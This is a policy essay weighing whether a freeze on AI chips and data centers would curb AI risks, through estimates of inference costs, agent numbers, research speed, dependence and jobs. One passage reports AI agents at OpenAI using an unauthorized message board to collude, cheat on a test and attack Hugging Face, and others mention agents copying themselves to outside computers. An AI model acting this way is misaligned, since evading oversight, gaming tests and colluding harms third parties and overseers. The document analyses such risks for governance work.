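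How long this protection lasts depends on how quickly the cost falls. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to Ord that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability has been falling roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27 percent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or a little over fivefold a year.

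A hundredfold cost disadvantage would disappear in two years if costs fell tenfold a year, or in a little over four years at the threefold rate in the running example. Epoch AI adds that the decline may slow, because models can probably shrink only so far before they lose their general abilities, and small models trained to imitate large ones tend to do better on tests than in practice.

Researchers also disagree about whether recent progress fits Ord's premise. Ord has since asked, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, whether agents are managing longer tasks only at rapidly rising cost. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates spending more computation on the same task from taking on bigger tasks, which naturally need more, just as a person would charge more for a week's work than for an hour's.

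In later work, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, compared the cost of AI work with the cost of paying a person to do it. Relative to human labor, the longer tasks that models completed were no more expensive than the shorter ones. Progress was also just as fast when Redwood limited spending to a fixed fraction of the human cost, from a quarter down to a thirty-second. Models complete few of the longest tasks, and those are probably the cheaper ones, so the comparison may make AI work look cheaper than it is. Still, the results make it look less likely that human-level systems will be very expensive at first.

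### Fewer agents that think for longer

A company or criminal with limited computing power can also choose between many short attempts and a few long ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured what longer attempts achieve by giving models different token budgets on hacking tasks. It reported the results as a time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the leading models' horizon from about 2 hours to 14.

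With 20 times the computation, models could complete tasks about seven times as long. About 8 percent of the tasks were solvable only with 10 million tokens or more. In a longer exercise that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model reached the end with fewer than 30 million tokens.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks and found that the benefit of larger inference budgets varied widely. Larger budgets helped with mathematics, hacking and command-line tasks. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. Newer models usually gained more from large budgets than older ones.

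Running more agents doesn't fully substitute for running one for longer. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget among several independent attempts worked best on questions that a model answers without tools, and worst on tasks where each action changes the agent's environment, such as programming. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* also found that long attempts and repeated attempts improve results in different ways. Someone with few chips and one difficult target would therefore often do better with a few long runs.

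Such a run needs very little hardware. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, 50 million tokens take about 10^19 FLOP. One H100 at a tenth of its peak speed could do that in about 14 hours, although in practice a model of this size would be spread over several chips. At the $10 per million output tokens that Epoch AI used for GPT-5, the run would cost at most $500. If a freeze raised the price tenfold, a serious criminal group could still afford it, although a student or small charity might give up.

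MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds diminishing returns to additional tokens and argues that training compute still limits what a model can do. But that limit may be well above the model's ordinary performance. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier version of Ord's paper, suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times as much inference, although many methods stop improving before that point.

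Safety testers need long runs as well. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* used 107 tasks, with five attempts at each and a budget of 50 million tokens per attempt, or up to 27 billion tokens in all. On the same assumptions, 310 H100s could process that many tokens in about a day, so a cap would leave plenty of capacity for such tests. But a company short of chips might test with smaller budgets, and would then underestimate what its model could do for someone willing to pay for more tokens.

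### How efficiency gains erode the cap

In the running example, efficiency triples each year, so after two years customers' 60 frozen units can run nine times as many agents of the same ability as at the start. Without the freeze, customers could run about 56 times as many. If the 60 units ran 25 million agents at the start, customers could run 225 million after two years with the freeze and 1.4 billion without it. If companies move 20 of the frozen units to research, the remaining 40 can run six times as many agents as all 60 did at the start.

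The freeze thus prevents most of the growth, but the number of agents still rises. Even if companies take 20 units from customers on the first day, customers can run as many agents as before within about four and a half months. A country without a freeze would reach the ninefold level after 13 months instead of 24, so a two-year freeze delays that level by about 11 months.

Different rates of efficiency growth give different delays, assuming that the stock of chips would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year and that customers keep their 60 units:

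| Yearly fall in computation per piece of work | Agents after two years, frozen | Agents after two years, no freeze | Delay at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no change | 6-fold | 24 months |
| 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold | 17-fold | 15 months |
| 3-fold | 9-fold | 56-fold | 11 months |
| 5-fold | 25-fold | 156-fold | 9 months |
| 10-fold | 100-fold | 625-fold | 7 months |

Published estimates cover this whole range and more. At the low end, *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses a price index for text and code models, adjusted for their test scores. It estimates that the price of a token of constant quality fell about 40 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with an uncertainty range of about 10 to 59 percent. At that rate, a dollar bought about 1.7 times as much each year as the year before. The price did not fall from January to July 2026.

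Zhu's data don't establish that the cost of completing a task has fallen. A newer model can cost less per token but use more tokens to finish a job. The evidence on tasks is limited, though, because Zhu applies token counts from July or August 2026 to all the earlier months and covers few of the cheapest models. Zhu cites a competing estimate that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, but says the index can't test it.

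Epoch AI found much faster declines when it tracked the cheapest model that could reach a fixed score. The price per token fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. For GPT-4's performance on PhD-level science questions, it fell 40-fold a year. The fastest declines were recent, and Epoch AI wasn't sure they would continue. It also said that these figures are a weak guide to the cost of reasoning models, and that developers may have tuned cheap models to do well on the tests.

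The estimates differ largely because they measure different things. Zhu's index covers models across the whole market, while Epoch AI's method follows only the cheapest model that passes a threshold. The cheapest model matters more for a cap, because a company that runs out of chips can switch routine work to it. But a price can also fall because chips got cheaper or sellers cut their profits, and neither lets a fixed set of chips do more work. The five- to tenfold estimate is therefore probably too high for a freeze that also bars chip swaps. A range of 1.7-fold to 5-fold a year seems reasonable, which implies that a two-year freeze causes a delay of 9 to 15 months.

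A government could prevent this erosion by reducing the permitted computing power each year. At the threefold rate, it would have to shut down two thirds of the remaining chips every year to keep the number of agents constant. S. 4214 and the other current proposals for a freeze don't include any such reductions.

### How few agents can do serious harm

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models shows that a small group of agents can cause a serious incident. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents that used an unauthorized message board to coordinate an attack lasting several days. About 1,200 agents used the board to help each other cheat on a test, and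 about 700 of them joined the attack (Greenblatt, 2026).

Under the assumptions in the first row of the table, 1,200 agents need the equivalent of about 40 H100s. With 300 billion parameters and a 2 percent effective share, they need about 640. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, so the agents probably used less than 0.05 percent of its capacity. Every freeze under discussion would leave OpenAI enough chips to run them. Aguirre's proposed rate cap wouldn't have stopped them either, even if a regulator had counted them all as one system, because it allows at least 50,000 H100s.

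Companies run far larger groups in ordinary work. Anthropic has reported about 30,000 agents running at once on one internal platform. Those agents would need between 1,100 and 16,000 H100s under the same two sets of assumptions. The higher figure is about 1.3 percent of the capacity Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

The incident gives some support to the view that the number of agents matters. The agents shared what they learned, and fifty of them might not have managed the same attack. A company with fewer chips would also run fewer tests, and so have fewer chances for such an accident. But according to Greenblatt, the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. Overseers would have needed to react within that time no matter how many other agents OpenAI was running.

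A cap should do most to reduce harms that grow with the number of agents. Fraud and spam are the clearest cases, because a criminal earns a little from each victim and needs many agents to reach many people. Everyday mistakes, such as deleted files and wrong advice, also increase roughly in proportion to use. So do the replacement of workers and the speed of automated research, although each has other limits.

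A cap does much less to reduce harms that depend on one agent's ability. Ord argues that someone who steals a model to get information about chemical or biological weapons needs very good answers to only a few questions, and can use a lot of inference on each. The same goes for breaking into one well-defended network. An agent that copied itself to outside computers would also need only a few chips to keep running, though its ability to spread would depend on how many more it could find.

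How much having fewer agents helps prevent rare disasters depends on how likely each agent is to cause one. Suppose that 25 million agents run for a year and each has a one in 100 million chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is about 22 percent, and with 84 percent fewer agents, or 4 million, it falls to 4 percent. If each agent's chance is instead one in a million, 25 million agents would cause 25 disasters on average and 4 million would cause four. That is a large reduction in harm, but the chance of at least one disaster is still 98 percent.

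This calculation assumes that agents fail independently, but agents running the same model often don't. They share weaknesses, and at OpenAI they passed methods to each other. If a fault appears in every copy under the same conditions, a hundred thousand copies may be as likely to reveal it as ten million. In that case, a cap would mainly reduce how much damage the agents could do before someone turned them off.

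## Testing whether a cap slows AI research and frontier capability

AI companies use inference to make their next models, so a cap could also delay more capable systems. How long any delay lasts depends on which inference the cap restricts and how well human and AI researchers can manage with fewer chips.

### How inference helps make the next model

In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at each problem are inference, and they use chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that chips reach 5 to 20 percent of their peak speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15 to 35 percent in ordinary training. Counting FLOP therefore understates how many chips the attempts take up.

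Reinforcement learning may have contributed a good deal to recent progress. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores, began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, though the timing doesn't prove that either caused it. A capacity cap limits how many attempts a model can make at tasks during this training, since the attempts need chips. A limit on external inference alone doesn't restrict them, and it may leave the company with more chips for them.

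Companies also use models to write training data for later models. Writing 20 trillion tokens with a 100-billion-parameter model takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the computation needed to train a model of the same size on them. If the company keeps only one token in ten, writing the data takes over three times as much computation as training on it. A capacity cap makes such data scarcer, but a company that expected the cap could stockpile the data beforehand. AI Futures Project names stockpiling as one of the main weaknesses even of a rule that reserves all computing power for customers.

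A limit on external inference affects only the training data that comes from customers' use. A company can train on records of its customers' sessions, and a rival can pose as a customer and train on the answers. Denain and Wu recount Anthropic's accusation that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude in this way. Even at 10,000 tokens per exchange, that is about 130 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of what OpenAI produced in a day in 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate. A limit would therefore have to be extremely tight to stop copying on that scale.

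Ord has pointed out that a company can turn long computation into lasting ability. It lets a model compute for a long time on each problem to get better answers than usual, then trains a model to give those better answers quickly. The company can repeat the process with the new model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way in 2017. A search through possible moves found better ones than the program's neural network first suggested, and training taught the network to suggest those. The method is harder to apply to open-ended work, where no rules determine which answer is better.

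If each answer takes 100 times the usual computation, the same chips produce a hundredth as many answers. A capacity cap would force a company to choose between better training examples and more of them. A limit on external inference would not affect how the company generates these examples.

The same is true of research agents, which run inside the company. Their use has grown fast. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had risen 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100 percent, it must have started at 1 percent or less. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what any company spends on inference for research.

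Revenue is the main thing a limit on external inference could reduce. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $4.5 billion and its expenses at about $9.7 billion, so sales covered a little under half of its costs. Investors paid for most of the rest because they expected larger sales later. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

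In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof says that lost revenue slows AI development indirectly. The effect might also be small. If customers together spend a fixed sum on AI, a limit raises the price and the company earns as much from fewer tokens. Under a capacity cap, the company can't spend that revenue on newly installed chips in the country, but it can still pay for staff, data from human experts and chips that smaller firms would otherwise rent.

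### When agents can replace experiments

AI research needs labor, from people or agents, to think of ideas, write code and interpret results. It also needs computing power to test those ideas in experiments. Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. Extra researchers can replace some experiments by designing the rest more carefully, or by predicting from small tests how a large model will behave. But if an idea can only be tested on thousands of chips, extra agents add nothing while they wait for those chips.

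Economists often describe such a choice with a constant-elasticity production function:

R = [γ × E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

R is research output, E is the computing power for experiments, L is research labor, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of experiments. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing power, a cost-minimizing company will use about σ percent more computing power per worker. When σ is close to 0, the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions. When σ is 1, the formula becomes E^γ × L^(1−γ), and when σ is very large, output is close to a weighted average of the inputs. The function has constant returns to scale, so doubling both inputs doubles output.

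Suppose that in the running example agents do all the research labor, and a law freezes only the hardware that runs them. After two years, the agents do nine times as much work as at the start, instead of the 56 times they would do without the freeze. Computing power for experiments still grows 6.25-fold, along with the general stock of chips. The table sets research labor and computing power for experiments to 1 at the start and gives them equal weight.

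| Research output after two years (start = 1) | No limit | Agents' hardware frozen | All computing power frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions (σ near 0) | 6.25 | 6.25 (not slowed) | 1 (84% slower) |
| Square root of the product (σ = 1) | 18.75 | 7.5 (60% slower) | 3 (84% slower) |
| Average (σ very large) | 31.25 | 7.6 (76% slower) | 5 (84% slower) |

With fixed proportions, even the frozen hardware supplies more agents than the experiments can use, so losing the other agents doesn't reduce research output. The better agents can replace experiments, the more research output falls when agents are lost. A freeze on all computing power instead leaves 16 percent of the experiments and 16 percent of the agents' work, so constant returns give 16 percent of the output for any value of σ.

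The 84 percent slowdown shrinks if people do much of the research, because a freeze on chips doesn't remove them. If people supply 95 percent of the labor at the start and their number stays the same, a freeze on all computing power makes research 73 to 76 percent slower, depending on σ.

These percentages compare the speed of research at the end of the second year. With agents doing all the labor, companies under the freeze would take two years to complete the research they would otherwise complete in 14 to 16 months, a delay of eight to ten months. This calculation still assumes that efficiency triples every year regardless of the freeze.

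### Evidence on the need for experiments

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of four AI developers. They had 27 company-year observations, running from 2014 to 2024 for DeepMind and starting later for OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over this period. If the companies responded by using much more compute per employee, that suggests compute can replace labor. A regression of compute per employee on wages relative to the price of compute gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so compute and labor looked like strong substitutes.

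The second version of Whitfill and Wu's model accounts for AI models getting larger. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers may need experiments close to the size of the leading models. The number they can run is roughly research compute divided by the compute of a leading training run, and each experiment has required more compute as models have grown. When Whitfill and Wu controlled for training compute, their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is not statistically different from zero, the value that implies fixed proportions.

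Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had to use staff numbers that include people outside research, and they filled gaps in the wage data from job advertisements and similar sources. They also assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Denain and Wu later estimated that final training runs made up only 9.6 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, which makes the rest about nine times as large.

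A ratio that is wrong but constant would not distort the first estimate. In the second, the assumed ratio determines the number of near-frontier experiments and puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which probably helps explain the very close fit. The first estimate's weakness is that σ dropped to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu priced computing power differently, and a value below 1 indicates complements.

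Under the second version, a freeze on all computing power might not slow the search for better algorithms at all, if experiments near the size of the leading models set the pace. In the running example, experiments and research agents start with 36 units and final training runs with 4, a ratio of nine to one. Two years later, without a freeze, they would have 225 and 25, which is the same ratio. A freeze would therefore make the leading models smaller, but companies could run as many experiments near the size of those models as they could without one. The 84 percent figure depends on measuring experiments in FLOP.

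Better algorithms might still be worth less if models stopped growing. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. According to Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training contributed about 2,700-fold, leaving a gain of only 2.6-fold that applies at any scale.

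This finding favors a cap, because limiting the size of training runs would also reduce the benefit of new algorithms. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers may have found algorithms suited to large models because they were planning to build large models. Under a freeze, developers would have a reason to look for algorithms that help at a fixed size.

### Whether research could accelerate without new chips

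The most worrying possibility is that AI systems improve AI research so much that progress keeps accelerating by itself. Cunningham and colleagues call this acceleration self-sustaining if it requires no growth in outside inputs such as staff and computing power. A construction freeze couldn't prevent self-sustaining acceleration, which by definition needs no new chips, but the acceleration would start from a smaller base. So it matters a good deal whether current AI research meets the conditions for it.

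In their model, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of three numbers. The first is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research inputs. Both have roughly tripled each year, so this ratio is about 1. The second is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on Epoch AI's index. The third is the number of index points gained each time efficiency grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). It is 6.5, or about 4.5 points per doubling. Progress accelerates if the product is above 1, which requires each point to add more than about 15 percent to research effort.

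Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain from reports by Anthropic's engineers that Claude makes them about four times as productive. They measure it from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to programmers was still in doubt. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, so the gain averages about 9 percent per point, and the strength of the loop is about 0.6. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But their estimate is an average over a period in which the gain per point was probably rising, so the latest models might be closer to the threshold.

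Revenue can strengthen the loop, because more capable models earn more money to spend on chips for training, experiments and agents. Cunningham and colleagues add the strength of these economic loops to that of the software loop, and progress accelerates if the sum is above 1. If software contributes 0.6, the economic loops would have to contribute more than 0.4. They haven't estimated the strength of the economic loops, which they expect to work more slowly than the software loop. A capacity cap would break the loops that depend on new chips, so it could prevent an acceleration that depended on investment, but not one that depended on software alone.

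Tadepalli's estimate of the software loop is less reassuring. In this model, computing power only runs research agents. For progress to keep accelerating, both the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of work it does per unit of computing power have to improve fast enough. Tadepalli estimates that this efficiency grows about 1.07 times as fast as research inputs. Anything above 1 is enough, but the 95 percent interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52. The corresponding figure for the share of tasks is 3.45.

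Both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations that drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of such an acceleration. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, so the share would be lower if experiments are a bottleneck. Neither condition includes the number of chips, so in this model a freeze can slow an acceleration but can't determine whether one happens.

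Tadepalli's formula also suggests when a limit on research agents would matter most. It treats research tasks as complements, so the tasks that only people can do hold back the rest. Suppose that agents can supply as much work as the human staff at the start, and that this grows ninefold with frozen hardware or 56-fold without a limit. With Tadepalli's main value for the elasticity between tasks, 0.61, the limit has these effects:

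| Share of research tasks that agents can do | Effect of freezing their hardware for two years |
|---|---|
| 25% | Research 4% slower |
| 50% | Research 20% slower |
| 90% | Research 78% slower |

A limit on the number of agents slows research only a little while people still have to do most kinds of research work, because extra agents soon run out of useful things to do. It would slow research far more once agents could do nearly everything. These figures are calculated with no limit on experiments and with agents able to do the same share of tasks whether or not their number is limited.

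### How much AI speeds up research today

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that AI was already speeding up the company's work and that the trend, "given enough compute", pointed to a system that could design its own successor. By a measure the company published in September, Claude led 26 percent of its AI research in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February.

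To build the measure, Anthropic divided its research work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and used its own models to rate how far AI had automated it. It published neither the list of tasks nor their ratings, as Tadepalli notes, so outsiders can't check the result.

A model that leads a quarter of the work doesn't necessarily make research a quarter faster, because the remaining work may limit the speed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Cunningham and colleagues report that by mid-2026 Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, but if writing code had been the bottleneck, progress should have sped up much more than it did.

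METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3, a range wide enough to be consistent with the system card's finding. It attributed about 80 percent of the speedup to AI, which contributed mostly by helping human researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

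METR also ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause of the speedup, so research can speed up without it, as critics of a cap would expect. But leading companies' total computing power was still growing throughout, and some of it ran the agents that helped the researchers. Nobody has yet observed whether research would still speed up if that total were held constant.

### Progress on the chips that already exist

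Final training runs take a small share of R&D compute spending, which gives critics a strong argument. Besides OpenAI's 9.6 percent, Denain and Wu put the share at 12.3 percent for the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax, counting its video models. In the running example, final runs use 4 of the 100 units. If they grew 2.5-fold a year, they would take three and a half years to fill the frozen stock. A company that gave its final runs priority could keep enlarging them for much of that time.

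Algorithms would improve while a cap was in place. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computation needed to train a model as capable as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell about 700-fold by 2026. They cite estimates of threefold to tenfold a year for more recent progress. At the threefold rate, the 4 units for final runs would achieve as much after two years as 36 units do at the start. Developers can also improve the tools, instructions and automatic checks around a model they have already trained, and testing these takes far less computation than training a new model.

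One reply is that companies need the remaining nine tenths of R&D compute to find out what works before they commit to a large run. Even MiniMax and Z.ai, which can copy the leaders, seem to need it, and Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for having a tenth of the leaders' computing power. felipecalerof adds that the value of some methods only becomes apparent at scale, and that reasoning would not have worked meaningfully in a model the size of GPT-2. Final runs also account for a somewhat larger share of FLOP than of dollars, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

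The critics also assume that efficiency would keep tripling every year under a freeze. Suppose that efficiency doubles whenever cumulative research doubles, which is close to the estimates of both Tadepalli and Cunningham and colleagues, and that research inputs tripled every year until the freeze. If the freeze then holds inputs constant, efficiency rises 3.2-fold in two years instead of ninefold. If agents do all the research labor and become more productive as efficiency rises, the gain is 4.4-fold when research output is the square root of the product of labor and experiments, and fivefold when it is their average. A freeze would therefore slow the efficiency gains that critics expect to undo it.

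After two years, efficiency gains of 3.2-fold to fivefold would let the 4 units for final runs do the work of 13 to 20 units. Without the freeze, 25 units with nine times the efficiency would do the work of 225. The companies would have reached the frozen level after seven to ten months without the freeze, so it would have delayed them by 14 to 17 months. If they moved 20 units from customers to final training runs, the delay would be four to six months.

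Companies could make that move only once, and it might not work as well as the arithmetic implies. Experiments and research agents would then have only 1.5 times as much computing power as the final runs, instead of nine times as much. Companies would be training models with six times as much computing power, but with far fewer experiments near that scale to find out what works.

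## Judging the effect on jobs, adoption and dependence on AI

A cap might also make offices, schools and governments slower to rely on AI. Supporters see this as a safety benefit even if no system ever escapes control, because a society that can't do without AI may lose the ability to correct it.

### What dependence looks like

Dependence isn't harmful in itself. Few people object to hospitals depending on electricity, for example. To judge whether a cap reduces harmful dependence, an assessor needs measurable signs of it.

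Outages give a rough test of dependence on AI, because they show how much work stops without it. Anthropic's service for software developers was available 98.95 percent of the time in the 90 days to April 8, 2026, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* (2026). That amounts to about 23 hours of downtime, compared with 13 minutes at the standard that established cloud providers usually meet. The software company Retool responded by switching to OpenAI, although its founder preferred Anthropic's model. The switch shows that Retool could do without one supplier, but not whether it could do without AI.

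Lost skills are harder to see, because nobody misses them while the AI keeps working. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) calls it "capability debt" when an employer saves on staff now and later lacks people who can maintain the systems it runs. An employer could check for lost skills by asking staff to do a task without AI once a year, or by counting its trainees.

Delegated decisions are easier to count. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend unsupervised. High numbers would need interpretation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on how people use language models in practice, points out that deferring to a model isn't always a problem.

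The most serious sign of dependence is an institution that could not switch an AI system off. For example, a tax office might have dismissed the staff who assessed returns and kept records that only its AI software can process. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes dependence from permanent disempowerment, which requires people to lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. The best single measure is therefore probably the time and money an institution would need to return to human work.

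### How human influence could erode

Economies, states and cultures mostly serve people's needs. Kulveit and colleagues think this is partly because people steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but mainly because the systems depend on people to function. About 60 percent of US GDP pays for labor, and workers spend their wages on things they want. Governments depend on taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they have reasons to educate people and avoid provoking them.

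If AI does the work, those reasons weaken. Kulveit and colleagues compare this situation to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to give them less say. A government that taxed AI companies instead of workers would be in a similar position. If it also had an army of machines, it would not need soldiers, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

People can lose influence to AI even if no AI system seeks power. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and countries face the same pressure from rivals. People also can't count on one institution to make up for the influence they lose in another. For example, a state that supports citizens who have lost their jobs gains power over them at the same time as it stops needing their taxes.

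Slower deployment might help because some defenses take time to develop. Societies took decades to become wary of spam, online radicalization and social media addiction. Kulveit and colleagues call this wariness cultural "antibodies", and they worry that AI will change culture faster than people can develop new ones. Companies can also adopt a technology faster than regulators can write rules for it.

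Kulveit and colleagues suggest mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI ownership of assets, and taxes on AI revenue, but they don't propose a cap on computing power. They expect even these measures to be mostly stopgaps. The more value a restriction sacrifices, the greater the incentive to evade it, and a country that acts alone may fall behind countries whose citizens have less influence. Their argument is also a projection. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress, and a cap would be an attempt to interrupt it.

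### Who would use the extra time

The freeze in the running example delays growth in the number of agents by roughly 9 to 15 months. That is enough time for a statistics office to add questions about AI to its surveys, or for a legislature to require a person to approve certain decisions, but too little to train a new generation of accountants. If nobody uses the delay to prepare, the country reaches the same level of dependence about a year later and is no better prepared for it.

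A freeze also has to come at the right time. felipecalerof thinks preparation for unemployment is most effective when displacement is just starting, because people can then see what AI does and politicians have a reason to act. A freeze that ended before then would use up public patience while little was happening.

New York paused state environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year and ordered its Department of Environmental Conservation to identify possible rules in the meantime, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). The department therefore has a task and a deadline, but the task concerns how data centers operate, and the department has no mandate to study how AI affects offices or schools. Brookings argues more generally that a moratorium works only if officials use it to gather data and reach agreements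 with companies and residents.

S. 4214 ties the end of its data center freeze to laws that protect displaced workers, which puts pressure on Congress to act but can't make it agree. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Senator Sanders's office, describes the aim as giving "democracy a chance to catch up". The bill's quarterly reports on data centers wouldn't show legislators how far the rest of the economy had come to depend on AI.

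### Whether computing power holds adoption back

A cap can slow adoption only if organizations would otherwise use the computing power it removes. Surveys of ordinary firms suggest that most use far less AI than they could already buy.

The National Bureau of Economic Research published a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. According to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), 69 percent of the firms used some form of AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and 28 percent never used it. About nine in ten firms reported that AI had had no effect on their employment or productivity over the previous three years. Adoption was still spreading, with the share of British firms using AI rising from 61 to 71 percent in about a year, as klementoninvesting (2026) notes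 in *High hopes*.

Goldman Sachs found a similar gap between having AI and relying on it when it surveyed 2,473 American small-business owners in August 2026. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86 percent used AI, up from 77 percent a year earlier, but only 15 percent had fully integrated it into their core operations. Three quarters of the users had no formal policy for employees' use of it, and 77 percent of all owners wanted more training and resources. Cost doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, since 73 percent of users paid nothing or less than $100 a month, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). The owners had all attended a Goldman Sachs training program, so they are probably more eager to try new methods than most owners.

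Some surveys showed AI use at work leveling off or falling during 2025. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* cites one in which the share of Americans using generative AI at work fell from 46 percent in June to 37 percent in September. A lack of chips is an unlikely explanation, because the tightest rationing came the following spring. A drop that large in three months may also reflect survey error more than a real change in use.

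Heavy users, by contrast, have begun to face usage limits and charges by the token. OpenAI processed 15 billion tokens a minute for its business and developer customers in late March 2026, up from 6 billion in October 2025, according to *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. The rent for one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips rose 48 percent in two months, to $4.08 an hour. Much of the new demand came from agents. GitHub, which hosts software projects, limited the use of its coding assistant in April, and OpenAI began charging companies for its coding agent by the token. The Decoder concluded that providers were increasingly pricing agents separately from ordinary chat.

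A shortage of computing power therefore restricts agents well before it restricts chat. In the running example, suppose chat and other light uses take 15 of the customers' 60 units, and agents take 45. If demand for light uses grows fivefold in two years while efficiency rises ninefold, light uses need only about 8 units at the end. Agents get the remaining 52, compared with 367 without the freeze. The freeze therefore cuts the agents' work by 86 percent without reducing light use.

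The initial split is a guess, and the result assumes that companies serve light users first and that customers would have wanted all those agents. Still, the result suggests that a cap would hardly change adoption as most surveys measure it. A cap could slow the spread of agents, which only 18 percent of the AI users in the Goldman Sachs survey had adopted. Agents are the systems most likely to take over whole jobs, so capacity may start to limit AI use just as dependence becomes more serious.

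### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence that AI is already affecting employment concerns people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare jobs with high and low exposure to AI. In the August 2026 version, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers in less exposed jobs. Employment in this age group had fallen by about 11 percent in the most exposed two fifths of jobs and grown by 10 percent in the rest, according to The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* (2026). Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than paying them less. Across all ages, employment barely differed between exposed and unexposed jobs.

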